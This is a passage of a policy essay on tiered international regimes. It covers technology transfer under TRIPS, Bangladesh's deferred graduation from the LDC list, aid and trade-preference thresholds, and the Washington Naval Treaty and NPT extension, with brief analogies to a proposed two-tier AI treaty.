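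*Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2* (van Weelde, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 708 programmes for 2018 to 2020 alone, in seven categories that include farming, health, climate and, more doubtfully, "business, trade and finance". A secretariat note (WTO, 2023) gives more than 754 for the same years, probably because it includes fields such as construction and mining, which the seven categories do not. Either figure is more than double what Moon found in nine years, but this does not show that technology transfer doubled. Fuller reporting alone would raise the count, and a breakdown by field does not show how many programmes would pass Moon's test.

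The LDC Group's *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018) made almost the same complaints as Moon had ten years earlier. Many reported programmes still had recipients that were not LDCs, and where the recipients were LDCs, the incentives led to no transfer. The group asked that governments report only incentives for LDCs and that the council discuss what counts as an incentive to a firm. It suggested, for instance, that rich governments could write technology transfer into the contracts they tender for projects in LDCs.

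LDCs have contributed to the problem, mostly because their delegations are tiny. In 2003, after Bangladesh had criticised the reports, the American delegate asked what exactly was wrong with his country's and never got an answer. Watal and Caminero found that no LDC had told the council of any on-the-ground assessment of whether a reported programme had worked. In 2011 the LDC group proposed a new table for the reports but made no demand about their content. *Meaningful Technology Transfer to the LDCs* (Moon, 2011) proposed a fuller monitoring mechanism. When the secretariat later surveyed the LDCs about their needs, the 18 that replied most valued government-funded joint research among the incentives on offer.

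Kolawole (2023) reviews the reports up to 2020 in a doctoral thesis, *Reimagining the Technology Transfer Obligation in Article 66*, and faults the article's design more than the way governments apply it. That seems right, because the duty has no definitions or amounts. A government can report almost any aid project under it, and an LDC that brought a case would struggle to prove a breach. As of 2008, no LDC had tried to bring one.

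In the latest attempt to fix this, the G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries, proposed only a list of examples of useful incentives before the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé. The South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) describes the list as voluntary and non-binding. In October 2000, the WTO's General Council had told the TRIPS Council to consider drawing up such a list, but in December 2025 the General Council could not agree on the new proposal. *MC14* (Kanth, 2026) reports that ministers discussed it in Yaoundé without reaching a decision and that the chair encouraged them to continue. The secretariat scheduled another three-day workshop for April.

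### The reply that technology is private

Rich countries' standard defence is that they do not own the technology. The EU told the TRIPS Council in 2003 that the private sector holds most of it, and that a transfer needs a willing buyer, a willing provider and technology that suits the local economy. According to the LDC group, some governments also say they can hardly ensure transfer when private contracts and rights govern the technology.

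The negotiators plainly knew that firms own most technology, so they wrote a duty to give firms incentives. If they had required governments to deliver technology, not owning it would be a good defence. A finance ministry that owns no patents can still pay a company to train engineers in Kampala. Australia's delegate once told the council that giving money to enterprises was possibly one of the most effective ways to meet the article's objectives.

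The G-90's list of other measures governments can use includes tax exemptions, risk insurance, extra points in public tenders for bidders with a technology transfer plan, and licences for technology from publicly funded research. The government may well own that technology, or at least be able to set conditions when it funds the research.

A better version of the reply is that incentives may not work. A firm has little reason to set up production where customers are poor, power is unreliable and few people can run the plant, and a subsidy large enough to persuade it might do more good as ordinary aid. Countries with large markets can demand technology as a condition of entry, as American officials accuse China of doing, but Malawi's market is too small for that. These are serious reasons to expect less from incentives, but they do not explain why governments would report programmes that are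 not aimed at LDCs.

Some technology did reach LDCs, for a different reason. Once India had to grant product patents, its generic firms could no longer freely copy new medicines at home, but they still could in an LDC. Watal and Caminero give the example of an Indian company that began producing newer HIV drugs in Uganda. They suggest that the LDCs' exemption may itself be one of the main incentives for technology transfer, from developing countries rather than rich ones. Uganda could benefit from the exemption without any action by a rich country's government.

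Companies also own most frontier AI models, so a government that promised other states access to them under a two-tier treaty could later give the same reply. Drafters could make that reply harder to give by having the government promise something it can buy and others can measure, such as a stated amount of computing time each year.

### What Bangladesh's drug makers will lose

Bangladesh has used the medicines exemption more than any other LDC. Its companies make nearly all the medicines used in the country and also export to many others. They can legally copy drugs still under patent elsewhere, a freedom their Indian competitors lost for new drugs in 2005.

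Bangladesh's exemptions from the patent rules end when it leaves the list of least developed countries (LDCs). UNCTAD confirms that they "fall away immediately" on graduation. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reports that this has been postponed to 24 November 2029. The remaining LDCs will keep their exemption for medicines until 2033. If the LDCs had been granted the 12 extra years after graduation that they requested in 2020, Bangladesh would have been exempt until 2041.

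Most of the drugs Bangladesh's factories make today should be safe from patent claims. Older drugs have no patents left to enforce, and TRIPS does not require a country to restore protection to an invention that has already fallen into the public domain there. A drug whose inventor published it years before 2029 will generally no longer count as new, so it cannot be patented in Bangladesh unless the patent office has accepted an application in the meantime. Under the 2015 waiver, Bangladesh may accept and hold such applications but does not have to.

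The loss is mainly in future products. According to The Daily Star's *Pharma industry's next big leap* (2026), Bangladeshi firms are moving beyond simple generics into biologics (medicines made from living cells), cancer drugs and active ingredients. Many biologics and cancer drugs are recent, and their successors will be patentable in Bangladesh from 2029. Manufacturers will then have to negotiate a licence, wait for the patent to expire or ask the government for a compulsory licence, which allows production without the owner's consent in return for payment. Compulsory licences are normally meant mainly for the home market, so they are a poor basis for exports. Bangladesh will also have to protect the clinical test data that inventors submit to regulators, which could make generics slower and more expensive to get approved, depending on how it writes the law.

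Graduation will probably affect patients too. At a discussion of life after graduation in September 2026, a speaker warned that some medicines would become more expensive, according to bdnews24's *এলডিসি পরবর্তী যুগ নিয়ে আলোচনা* (2026). India's experience suggests that Bangladesh's drug industry can survive, since Indian companies remained among the world's largest suppliers of generics after 2005. However, those companies were bigger and more experienced than Bangladesh's, and had known their deadline for a decade. Bangladesh can still copy parts of India's law, such as the limit on patents for new forms of old drugs, as any WTO member can.

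Graduation will also end Bangladesh's claim to incentives under Article 66.2. Bangladesh was among the five LDCs with the most reported programmes from 2018 to 2020, but nobody has worked out how much it benefited from them.

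## Leaving the LDC list, trade preferences and cheap loans

When Bangladesh leaves the LDC list, it will lose its patent exemptions and, after a delay, its duty-free entry to the European Union. The United Nations list is the clearest merit test now in use for moving countries between tiers. Unlike self-declared status in the WTO, it relies on published thresholds, independent experts who apply them and a review every three years.

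### Three indicators and two reviews

The General Assembly created the LDC category in 1971. The Committee for Development Policy, a group of experts that advises the UN's Economic and Social Council, measures countries against three criteria: income per person, a human assets index, and an economic and environmental vulnerability index. The human assets index combines six indicators of health and education, such as child mortality and literacy. The vulnerability index combines eight indicators, including remoteness and dependence on agriculture, and a higher score means greater vulnerability. UN DESA's *2024 Country Snapshots* (2025) lists all fourteen indicators for each country.

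The table shows the thresholds from the 2024 review next to Bangladesh's latest scores. The thresholds come from the United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category*, and the scores come from *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* (2026), a summary of the committee's assessment by the consultancy LightCastle Partners.

| Criterion | To join the list | To leave it | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | below $1,088 | $1,306 or more | $2,921 |
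| Human assets | 60 or less | 66 or more | 79.4 |
| Vulnerability | 36 or more | 32 or less | 23.7 |

The income threshold for leaving the list is deliberately set 20% above the threshold for joining (1,088 × 1.2 ≈ 1,306), so that a country does not move on and off the list with every good or bad harvest.

A country joins the list only if it meets all three criteria and agrees to join. Ghana, Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe qualified but declined. To become eligible to leave, a country must pass two of the three tests at two consecutive reviews. It can also qualify on income alone if its income per person is at least three times the usual threshold, which came to $3,918 in 2024 after tripling. Equatorial Guinea left this way in 2017 because of its oil income, despite poor scores for health and education.

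The committee then recommends the country for graduation unless it sees a significant risk that the country will soon fall back. The Economic and Social Council endorses the recommendation, and the General Assembly makes the final decision, which starts a preparatory period. The standard period is three years, but the committee has found that countries need five and now normally asks for five, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025).

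Until the Assembly sets a date for a country to leave the list, the country stays on it if governments do nothing. Once the date is set, the country leaves automatically unless those who want a delay win a vote.

### Nine departures since 1971

Nine countries have left in 55 years, and the WTO (2026) counts 43 that remain.

| Country | Year it left |
|---|---|
| Botswana | 1994 |
| Cabo Verde | 2007 |
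| Maldives | 2011 |
| Samoa | 2014 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 2017 |
| Vanuatu | 2020 |
| Bhutan | 2023 |
| São Tomé and Príncipe | 2024 |
| Laos | 2026 |

That is a low total, though eight of the nine have left since 2007 and another 13 are on the path to graduation. Most of the nine are small, and before Laos, no country with more than about 2.5 million people had graduated. The slow pace is mainly due to slow development rather than the procedure. By the committee's account, most LDCs fell further behind other developing countries during the category's first two and a half decades, and many are still far below the thresholds, often because of war.

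The procedure has delayed graduation for some countries that qualified. The committee recommended Tuvalu in 2012, and the Economic and Social Council has still not decided. Kiribati is also waiting. Both pass on income and human assets but are low-lying atolls, among the places most exposed to rising seas. According to UNCTAD, a highly vulnerable country is eligible only if it passes the other two tests by a wide enough margin. Even so, it is hard to argue that Tuvalu has overcome its problems, and the council has responded by postponing the decision rather than changing the criteria.

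### Three more years for Bangladesh

Bangladesh passes all three tests, and its income is more than twice the current threshold of $1,346. Its exit process began in 2018 and was due to end in 2024, but it received two extra years because of the pandemic, which moved the date to 24 November 2026.

Apparel Resources reports that parts of the business community wanted six more years before graduation. The interim government decided in March 2025 to go ahead with it anyway. An elected government took office on 17 February 2026 and asked for three more years the next day.

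According to LightCastle Partners, the request rested on nine shocks. The committee had considered four of them in 2024, including the pandemic's after-effects and the war in Ukraine, and had concluded then that no extension was necessary. The other five were new or had become worse:

- conflict in the Middle East, especially the war in Iran, which threatened imports of liquefied gas from Qatar;
- the failure of WTO members to agree on support for countries leaving the list;
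- newly reported irregularities in the banks;
- the change of government after the 2024 uprising;
- a funding crisis for more than a million Rohingya refugees.

The dates slightly weaken this case. Bangladesh sent its letter ten days before the war in Iran began and more than a month before the WTO meeting, so those events strengthened the request but cannot have prompted it. The banking trouble and the change of government were domestic, but the committee had written a year earlier that it would recommend extensions for external shocks.

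In May, the committee found a very low risk that Bangladesh would fall back below the thresholds, but accepted that recent crises had disrupted its preparations. The United Nations' *Bangladesh graduation status* records that the committee considered an extension appropriate, provided that Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms. The committee preferred an extension of less than three years. The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026) quotes its reasoning that a longer stay on the list would postpone the benefits of leaving, such as overcoming dependence on preferences. Bangladesh's government had described the same assessment as a "positive position" on its request for an extension.

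The General Assembly granted the full three-year deferral on 29 October (30 October in Dhaka). Bangladesh and Nepal are due to leave the LDC list on 24 November 2029. bdnews24's *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) reports that Uruguay introduced the resolution for the developing countries' group, no country opposed it, and Bangladesh's foreign minister chaired the meeting as president of the Assembly. France, Canada and the EU supported the delay but urged Bangladesh to press ahead with reforms.

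Nepal's case differs from Bangladesh's because Nepal qualified by a smaller margin. When the committee recommended Nepal for graduation in 2021, the country met the thresholds for human assets and vulnerability but not for income.

### The case against the delay

Few critics of the decision deny that Bangladesh is in trouble. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh’s LDC Graduation* calls the graduation "earned but not ready" and finds some merit in the argument that one crisis after another used up the preparatory period. Critics object that more time will not help unless the government uses it, and its recent record is poor. Bad loans rose from 30.6% of all bank lending in December 2025 to 32.3% three months later. Tax revenue fell from 7.2% of national output to less than 7% in a year.

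The committee said the extension should prompt reform, not delay it, according to The Daily Star's *LDC graduation*. It has also said that it will not support another one. But nothing enforces the reform condition. Graduation depends on the three indicators, so if Bangladesh still passes in 2029, it will leave the list whatever it has done about its banks. If it has done nothing and asks for another extension, the committee can refuse to support it, but the General Assembly decides, and it has just granted a longer delay than the committee thought best.

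All five earlier extensions were also for three years, which supports Bangladesh's case. They went to the Maldives and Samoa after tsunamis, Vanuatu after a cyclone, Angola after the oil price fell, and the Solomon Islands after disasters and unrest. Some delay seems reasonable because a war had just disrupted Bangladesh's energy supply. The case for a full three years is weaker and rests mainly on the earlier extensions.

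Laos left the list on schedule, on the date also set for Bangladesh. It had gone through its own severe debt and currency crisis a few years earlier. Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026) reports that Laos met all three criteria in 2021 and had continued to meet them since, and that its government had treated graduation as a national priority since 2000.

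Laos also had much less to lose. The EU buys only about 7% of its exports, and most of its trade is with Thailand, Vietnam and China under regional agreements that do not depend on LDC status. Bangladesh sells mostly clothing, and the EU is its largest market. LightCastle Partners cites UNCTAD modelling in which Bangladesh's exports fall by 28% if it moves from the EU's duty-free scheme for LDCs to the standard scheme for developing countries. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of the size of the loss from that of their other differences, but the comparison suggests that passing the test matters less to a government than what it loses by leaving the list.

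### What support is left after graduation

The loss would be easier to accept if it came gradually, as it does in the European market, where the EU keeps its LDC tariffs for three years after a country graduates. Under its new graduation date, Bangladesh should therefore keep its access until late 2032, eleven years after the General Assembly first approved its exit.

WTO rules are less lenient towards graduates. In October 2023 members encouraged each other to withdraw graduates' duty-free access gradually, and in 2024 they let graduates keep LDC technical assistance for three years. LDCs also wanted to keep their special treatment under WTO agreements, including on subsidies, patents and farming, for a time after graduation. Ministers failed to agree on this in Yaoundé in March 2026. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* attributes the failure partly to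 the same dispute over digital customs duties that held up WTO reform. The committee then counted the failure among the reasons for giving Bangladesh more time, and governments postponed the country's graduation.

The committee has proposed a fixed transition of nine years after graduation, during which it would keep monitoring the country. It also wants to let a country return to the list if it stops meeting the criteria in that period. Both ideas would make leaving less frightening, though adding nine years to the five-year preparatory period would make the process very long, at 14 years.

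### Trade policy after a preference ends

Evidence can partly answer whether leaving a lower tier hurts a country. There is better evidence on the effects of losing trade preferences and cheap loans than of leaving the LDC list, because few countries have left it.

Under the Generalized System of Preferences, rich countries charge lower tariffs on many goods from developing countries without asking for anything in return. The United States started its version in 1976 and can remove countries that become rich or competitive. It removed Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in January 1989.

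Özden and Reinhardt (2005), in *The Perversity of Preferences*, studied how removing trade preferences affects a country's own trade policy. They argue that in ordinary trade bargaining, a country gets better access abroad by cutting its own tariffs, so its exporters have a reason to lobby for those cuts against the local firms that want protection. A preference gives exporters that access without requiring tariff cuts in return, so they stop lobbying and the protected firms win. The preference can also discourage exports, because a country that exports too much of a product may lose its preference on it.

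They tested this with data on 154 developing countries from 1976 to 2000, comparing countries that the United States had removed with those still eligible. The removed countries adopted more liberal trade policies, and the result held for several measures of openness.

The effect of removal is hard to isolate because the United States picks successful exporters, which may be about to open their markets anyway. In the 1980s it was also pressing South Korea and Taiwan directly to do so. Özden and Reinhardt corrected for this selection statistically and still found the effect. Such corrections require a cause of removal that has no other influence on trade policy. These causes are hard to find, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its exact size. A more open trade policy also doesn't show that removal made a country richer.

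Bangladesh is a small example of the mechanism. As the loss of its preferences approached, it negotiated a trade agreement with Japan that covers about 97% of its exports. The two countries signed it on 6 February 2026, twelve days before Bangladesh asked for its extension. In November Bangladesh's commerce minister said that talks on further agreements were moving forward, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh seeks World Bank support for trade reforms, export diversification* (2026). If Özden and Reinhardt are right, the extra three years make those agreements a little less urgent.

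Delaying graduation will not preserve Bangladesh's whole advantage either. The country may keep its EU tariff preference until 2032, but its main competitors may obtain something similar in the meantime. Vietnam is due to gain tariff-free access to the EU in January 2027, and India concluded trade negotiations with the EU in January 2026.

### Growth after the cheap loans stop

The evidence on aid suggests the opposite. The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and very cheap loans to poor countries. Since 1987 it has used an income line to help decide which countries are eligible. For the year to June 2025, the line was $1,335 per person. Aid to a country above the line usually starts to fall, but it does not stop all at once, because the Bank also considers whether the country can borrow elsewhere.

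*The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack, Xu and Zou, 2017) used that line as a natural experiment, studying the 35 countries that crossed it from below between 1987 and 2010. Ordinary comparisons of aid and growth are nearly useless for measuring aid's effect, because donors give more to countries that are doing badly. The income line helps avoid this problem because the Bank adjusts it only for inflation, not to suit any one country's prospects.

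Aid fell by about 59% as a share of national income after a country crossed the income threshold. Other donors also cut their aid instead of making up for the World Bank's withdrawal. The four economists used this fall to estimate that one percentage point more aid, measured as a share of national income, raises growth per person by about 0.35 points a year, mainly through investment.

Suppose (the starting figure is invented) that a country receives aid worth 5% of its income. A fall of 59% takes away 2.95 points, and

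2.95 × 0.35 ≈ 1.0.

The country would then grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than if the aid had continued. That is a large loss for a country growing at 4% per person, and it would happen because the country had done well enough to lose the aid.

The estimate calls for caution, partly because it covers only thirty-five countries. Countries also often cross the line after a period of unusually fast growth, which tends to slow whether or not aid falls. The economists tried to correct for this, but it is difficult to do so completely. The finding also applies less well to Bangladesh, which would mainly lose trade preferences and receives little aid for its size.

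The two studies are compatible, since Özden and Reinhardt measured what governments did to their tariffs, while Galiani and his colleagues measured how fast economies grew when financial help was withdrawn. Together, the findings suggest that ending a privilege can improve a government's policies, but ending financial help too quickly does real damage. That supports both the committee's view that Bangladesh had something to gain from leaving sooner and its request for longer and better-supported transitions.

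### Incomes just below the line

If a country loses more than half its aid when its national income passes a threshold, its government has a reason to under-report that income. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) looked for signs of this in *Does It Pay to Be Poor?*

Kerner and his colleagues started from the fact that the IDA line has no economic meaning. If the figures were honest, only chance would put more countries just below it than just above. A cluster just below would be suspicious, like a cluster of taxpayers who all declare slightly less than the amount at which a higher rate begins. They found signs of such clustering among countries that depended heavily on aid, which have the most to lose.

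This evidence is indirect and does not prove that any particular government has understated its national income. But a government could do so without inventing numbers. National income in a poor country includes large estimates for informal trade and small farms, and statisticians have to update their methods from time to time. When Ghana did so in 2010, its measured output rose by about 60%. A finance ministry that wanted its country to look poor could delay such an update for a few years by underfunding its statistics office.

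The LDC test is somewhat harder to manipulate. It combines fifteen figures, including income, and a country has to hide its progress on at least two of the three criteria to avoid graduation. Child deaths and school attendance are also measured in household surveys that international agencies help run. Bangladesh did not dispute its scores and did not need to, because it could ask the General Assembly for more time.

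### Countries that went back, and one that stayed

Graduation from IDA has sometimes been temporary. Nigeria graduated in 1965 and returned in 1989. Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Honduras, Nicaragua and several others came back in the early 1990s after a decade of debt crises. Indonesia left in 1980, returned after the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and left again in 2008. Sri Lanka graduated in 2017, defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022 and regained access that December.

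These returns are better seen as a safeguard than as evidence that countries graduated too early. Because a country can go back, a mistake or a disaster does not trap it in the wrong tier, which makes it safer to let the country leave. The LDC list has no proper equivalent, since a country that left would have to qualify again from the beginning on all three criteria. That is a reasonable argument for the committee's proposed readmission procedure, and probably one reason governments ask for delays instead.

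China, by contrast, left IDA in 1999 but continued to borrow from the World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which charges more than IDA but less than most countries would pay on the market. That arm also has an income threshold. In 2019 it was about $7,000 per person, and China's income was about $10,000. Exceeding the threshold only starts a discussion about graduation and does not oblige a country to stop borrowing.

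In the year to June 2019 the World Bank lent China about $1.3 billion, down from $2.4 billion two years earlier. That December its board adopted a plan to lend another $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year until 2025, over the objections of the US Treasury. President Trump wrote on Twitter that the Bank should stop lending to China. The Bank had good reasons to continue, because China repays reliably, the interest helps to cover the Bank's costs, and many of the projects dealt with pollution and climate change. But those reasons would apply equally to a borrower of any income. South Korea stopped borrowing from the Bank in 1995 and needed emergency loans within three years.

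An income threshold can therefore work in at least three ways. India's graduation under the WTO's subsidies agreement was automatic. Leaving the LDC list requires a decision, which governments can postpone. China's crossing of the threshold led to a discussion, and both the borrower and the lender preferred to continue the loans.

### India's case against European tariff preferences

Those examples concern moving from one tier to another. A WTO case from 2004 concerned who may be in a favoured tier at all.

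The EU gave extra tariff cuts to twelve countries on the ground that they were fighting drug production and trafficking. Eleven were in Latin America and the twelfth was Pakistan, which competes with India in textiles. India complained that this broke the Enabling Clause, the 1979 decision that lets rich members give developing countries better terms. A footnote to the clause refers to "non-discriminatory" preferences.

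India argued that the EU had to give the same preferences to every developing country, apart from extra help for LDCs. The first panel to hear the case largely agreed. In April 2004 the Appellate Body overturned that part of the decision. Its members reasoned that developing countries have different needs, and that the clause asks rich countries to respond to those needs. A rich country may therefore treat them differently, but it must meet three conditions:

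- the difference responds to a need in development, finance or trade;
- an objective standard establishes that the need exists;
- every country with that need can have the same treatment.

The EU still lost, because its list was closed. It had no published criteria for getting on the list, no procedure for adding a country and no way to remove one whose drug problem had ended. A thirteenth country with the same problem could have received the same tariffs only if the EU had changed its law.

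From 2005 the EU replaced the scheme with GSP+. A country can apply if its exports meet a test of economic vulnerability and it has ratified a list of conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good government. Pakistan did not qualify at first because it supplied more than 1% of the EU's preferential imports. The EU later raised the limit to 2%, and Pakistan joined in 2014. The new criterion was objective and open to all, but the EU could still change which countries met it by changing the limit.

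The ruling interprets one clause of trade law and would not bind the parties to an AI treaty, but its test still helps answer the complaint that a line is arbitrary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date would fail that test. A criterion based on inspected data-centre security would be more likely to pass, provided the inspectors applied it to every state, including those already in the upper tier.

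### Who asks for the delay

In all these cases, the state that benefits from the tier wants to stay in it. Bangladesh asked for an extension, some aid-dependent governments seem to have kept their reported incomes down, and China continued to borrow. Those granting the benefits rarely resist very hard. Three more years of duty-free access for Bangladeshi shirts cost European consumers nothing, and no government wanted to be the one to speak against Bangladesh.

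An AI treaty that gave its upper tier wider permissions would reverse these incentives. A state below the compute threshold would be tempted to exaggerate its safeguards rather than its poverty, and inspectors would have to check for that instead.

The Bangladesh decision would then be a worrying model. Bangladesh had met every criterion, but governments could still lawfully postpone its graduation because of a war, a stalled negotiation and weak banks. Bangladesh wanted the postponement, but if the parties to an AI treaty copied the same extension clause, the incumbents could cite a cyberattack or an international crisis to hold back a state that had met every criterion and did not want to wait.

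## Naval and nuclear limits with end dates or exceptions

Bangladesh and China wanted to stay in their tiers, but arms control treaties often put the weaker party under the tighter limit, so that party wants either to leave its tier or to have everyone else join it. A state below a compute threshold would probably want the same. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared several arms control treaties for a proposal about AI and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Drafters have mostly relied on dates and notice periods instead.

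### Five tons to three

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship-building race that none of them could comfortably afford. They ended it with the Washington Naval Treaty of 6 February 1922, which France and Italy also signed. The five powers agreed to scrap or abandon many ships, to lay down almost no new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, and to each accept a cap on total tonnage. The figures below come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

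| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

For both kinds of ship, the United States and Britain could each have five tons for every three of Japan's. Their tonnage was capped too, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no cap on the arsenals of its five nuclear-weapon states.

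Japan's navy had wanted a ratio of ten to seven. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, its planners calculated that they needed at least 70% of an opponent's strength to win a war close to home in the western Pacific. American planners had reached much the same figure, so they held out for 60%, and no ratio could have made both navies feel safe.

Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% anyway. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, shows that Kato expected Japan to do worse without a treaty, because American shipyards could easily outbuild Japan's. He thought it better to keep the stronger powers "tied down" to a ratio.

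In return for accepting the ratio, Japan also gained some security. Article XIX barred the three largest naval powers from adding bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have had no strongly defended base nearby. Because Japan was giving up security, getting some back probably did more to make the ratio acceptable than money would have.

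Part of the navy never accepted it. Costlow repeats a story that on the day of the decision another senior officer, Kato Kanji, shouted in tears that "war with America starts now". Competition moved to cruisers, since the treaty limited their size but not their number. The powers capped cruisers as well at London in 1930. That November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi Osachi, the prime minister who had forced the London agreement through. Hamaguchi died the following year.

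### Japan's notice

Article XXIII kept the Washington treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. If no party had given notice by the end of 1934, the treaty would continue until two years after one did. Notice from any one party ended the treaty for all five, so a lower-tier state had the same power to end it as an upper-tier one.

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty as early as its terms allowed. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* explained that Japan wanted to discontinue the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly with it, but all of them had refused. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, the American secretary of state, Hull (1934), acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty and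 pointed out that two years remained in which to negotiate.

At the negotiations in London, Japan proposed replacing the tiered limits with a "common upper limit", a single cap on naval strength for every power. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Japan hoped for a cap low enough that it would have to give up many of its own ships. The larger navies would have had to scrap more, while the smaller ones could have built up to the cap.

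The United States refused. Davis argued that countries with long sea routes and scattered possessions need larger navies to be equally secure, and that nobody can change geography. His government offered to cut every fleet by the same proportion, which would have preserved the ratio. *Impasse Reached*, a newspaper report from London, records that the Japanese delegation decided to withdraw after the meeting of 15 January 1936. The treaty lapsed on schedule at the end of that year, which ended the limits on everyone.

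Japan probably would not have kept to a low common cap. Saito had promised that Japan did not intend "naval aggrandisement", but in 1934 Japanese designers were already starting work on battleships of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty maximum was 35,000. Japan had also seized Manchuria in 1931. Still, the American position suited American interests. Davis called the existing ratio as near to equal security as was humanly possible, although Japan, which had the smaller allowance, had just said it disagreed.

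Costlow, who is fairly sceptical of arms control, thinks the treaty harmed the countries that wanted to keep it. Britain and the United States were slow to build even up to their limits, partly because they expected further agreements, and in 1941 Japanese planners saw a chance to strike before the Americans caught up. A party that plans to leave on a known date can prepare while the others still hope for renewal.

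### The 25-year clause

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also has a time clause, but no single party can use it to end the treaty for everyone. Graham traced the clause's history in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* in 1989, six years before he led the American effort to make the treaty permanent.

The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 both provided for a treaty of unlimited duration, which any party could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Italy, West Germany and Switzerland wanted more freedom. The Italian delegate warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset", and the Swiss government said non-nuclear states could not tie their hands indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their weapons. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every government that had not given notice.

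The compromise of January 1968 became the second paragraph of Article X. After 25 years, a conference would decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, for one more fixed period, or for several.

Expiry in 1995 was not among the options. Singh's description of a treaty with a fixed term of 25 years is therefore not quite right, although he was in good company. In 1988 India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995, and Nigeria said the same. Gandhi wanted a replacement in which the nuclear powers would eliminate their weapons by 2010 and everyone else would stay without them. (That would have been a sunset on the difference, with the restriction left in place.)

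Graham concluded that the treaty would continue indefinitely even if the conference reached no decision or nobody attended. As a lawyer for the American arms control agency, he had an interest in that conclusion, and he cites the scholar Fischer, who thought a majority could end the treaty after 25 years. But the treaty's wording supports Graham fairly well. He also argued that the conference could not attach new conditions, because that would require an amendment, which every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty would have to approve.

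The non-nuclear states could still have ended the treaty slowly by choosing one more fixed period and letting it run out. The main danger, Graham notes, is that governments facing a known end date would feel pressure to be ready to acquire nuclear weapons the day after.

### How the treaty became permanent

The conference opened in New York in April 1995 with three proposals. Canada proposed an indefinite extension and eventually had 111 sponsors, Indonesia and 13 others favoured rolling 25-year periods, and Mexico had its own text. According to the Acronym Institute, the parties could not agree on how to vote, so the conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, got them to agree that a majority supported indefinite extension. The decision, published by the United Nations (1995), is based on the existence of that majority, and no vote was held.

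Several governments objected as soon as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate denied that there was a consensus and said a secret ballot would have produced a different result. He called the extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states that might be read as making their status legal for eternity. His objection was the part of the apartheid charge that concerned permanence. Iran's delegate said the nuclear states and their allies had sought support "by any means possible", but he accepted the result and described it as a "conditional" indefinite extension.

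He was referring to what the non-nuclear states had received in exchange. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe a package that Indonesia and South Africa did much to shape:

- a stronger review process, with a conference every five years and preparatory meetings before each one;
- a programme of disarmament, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by September 1996, talks on a ban on producing material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals;
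- a principle that countries outside the treaty should get new nuclear supplies only if they accept inspection of all their nuclear material;
- a resolution supporting a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

Whether the extension was conditional is still disputed. The operative sentence contains no condition, and no clause restores the old time limit if the nuclear states fail to meet their commitments. The preamble only emphasises the other decisions. In Graham's view, the conference could not have done more without amending the treaty.

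Indonesia's proposal for rolling extension periods might have left the non-nuclear states with more leverage. Malaysia's delegate argued that rolling periods would have amounted to indefinite extension while giving the parties a legal basis for judging the nuclear states' performance. *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025), a collection of specialists' opinions from the PIR Center, a Russian institute, presents the opposite view, including the claim that a fixed-term extension would have been a death sentence. That claim is strongest against a single further term.

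The renewal gave the non-nuclear states real influence, but only once. Most of them wanted the ban on new nuclear-weapon states to continue, so they could not credibly threaten to block the renewal.

### What became of the package

Only the test ban had a deadline, which negotiators met when the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in September 1996. The treaty has never entered into force. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine states whose ratification is still missing, including the United States, Russia and China. Talks on banning the production of bomb material have not led to a treaty. In Nosenko (2026), *The Middle East and the NPT*, the Egyptian diplomat Nabil Fahmy complains that the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored the resolution on a Middle East zone but have not seriously pursued it in 30 years.

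Malaysia's delegate put American and Russian stockpiles at 40,000 warheads in 1995, and the two countries now have somewhat over 10,000, including retired ones. The 1995 package probably contributed little to this reduction, since the Cold War had ended and the two governments were already negotiating cuts with each other. Their last agreement, New START, expired in February 2026. Kimball points out that no agreed limits now apply to the two largest arsenals, for the first time since 1972.

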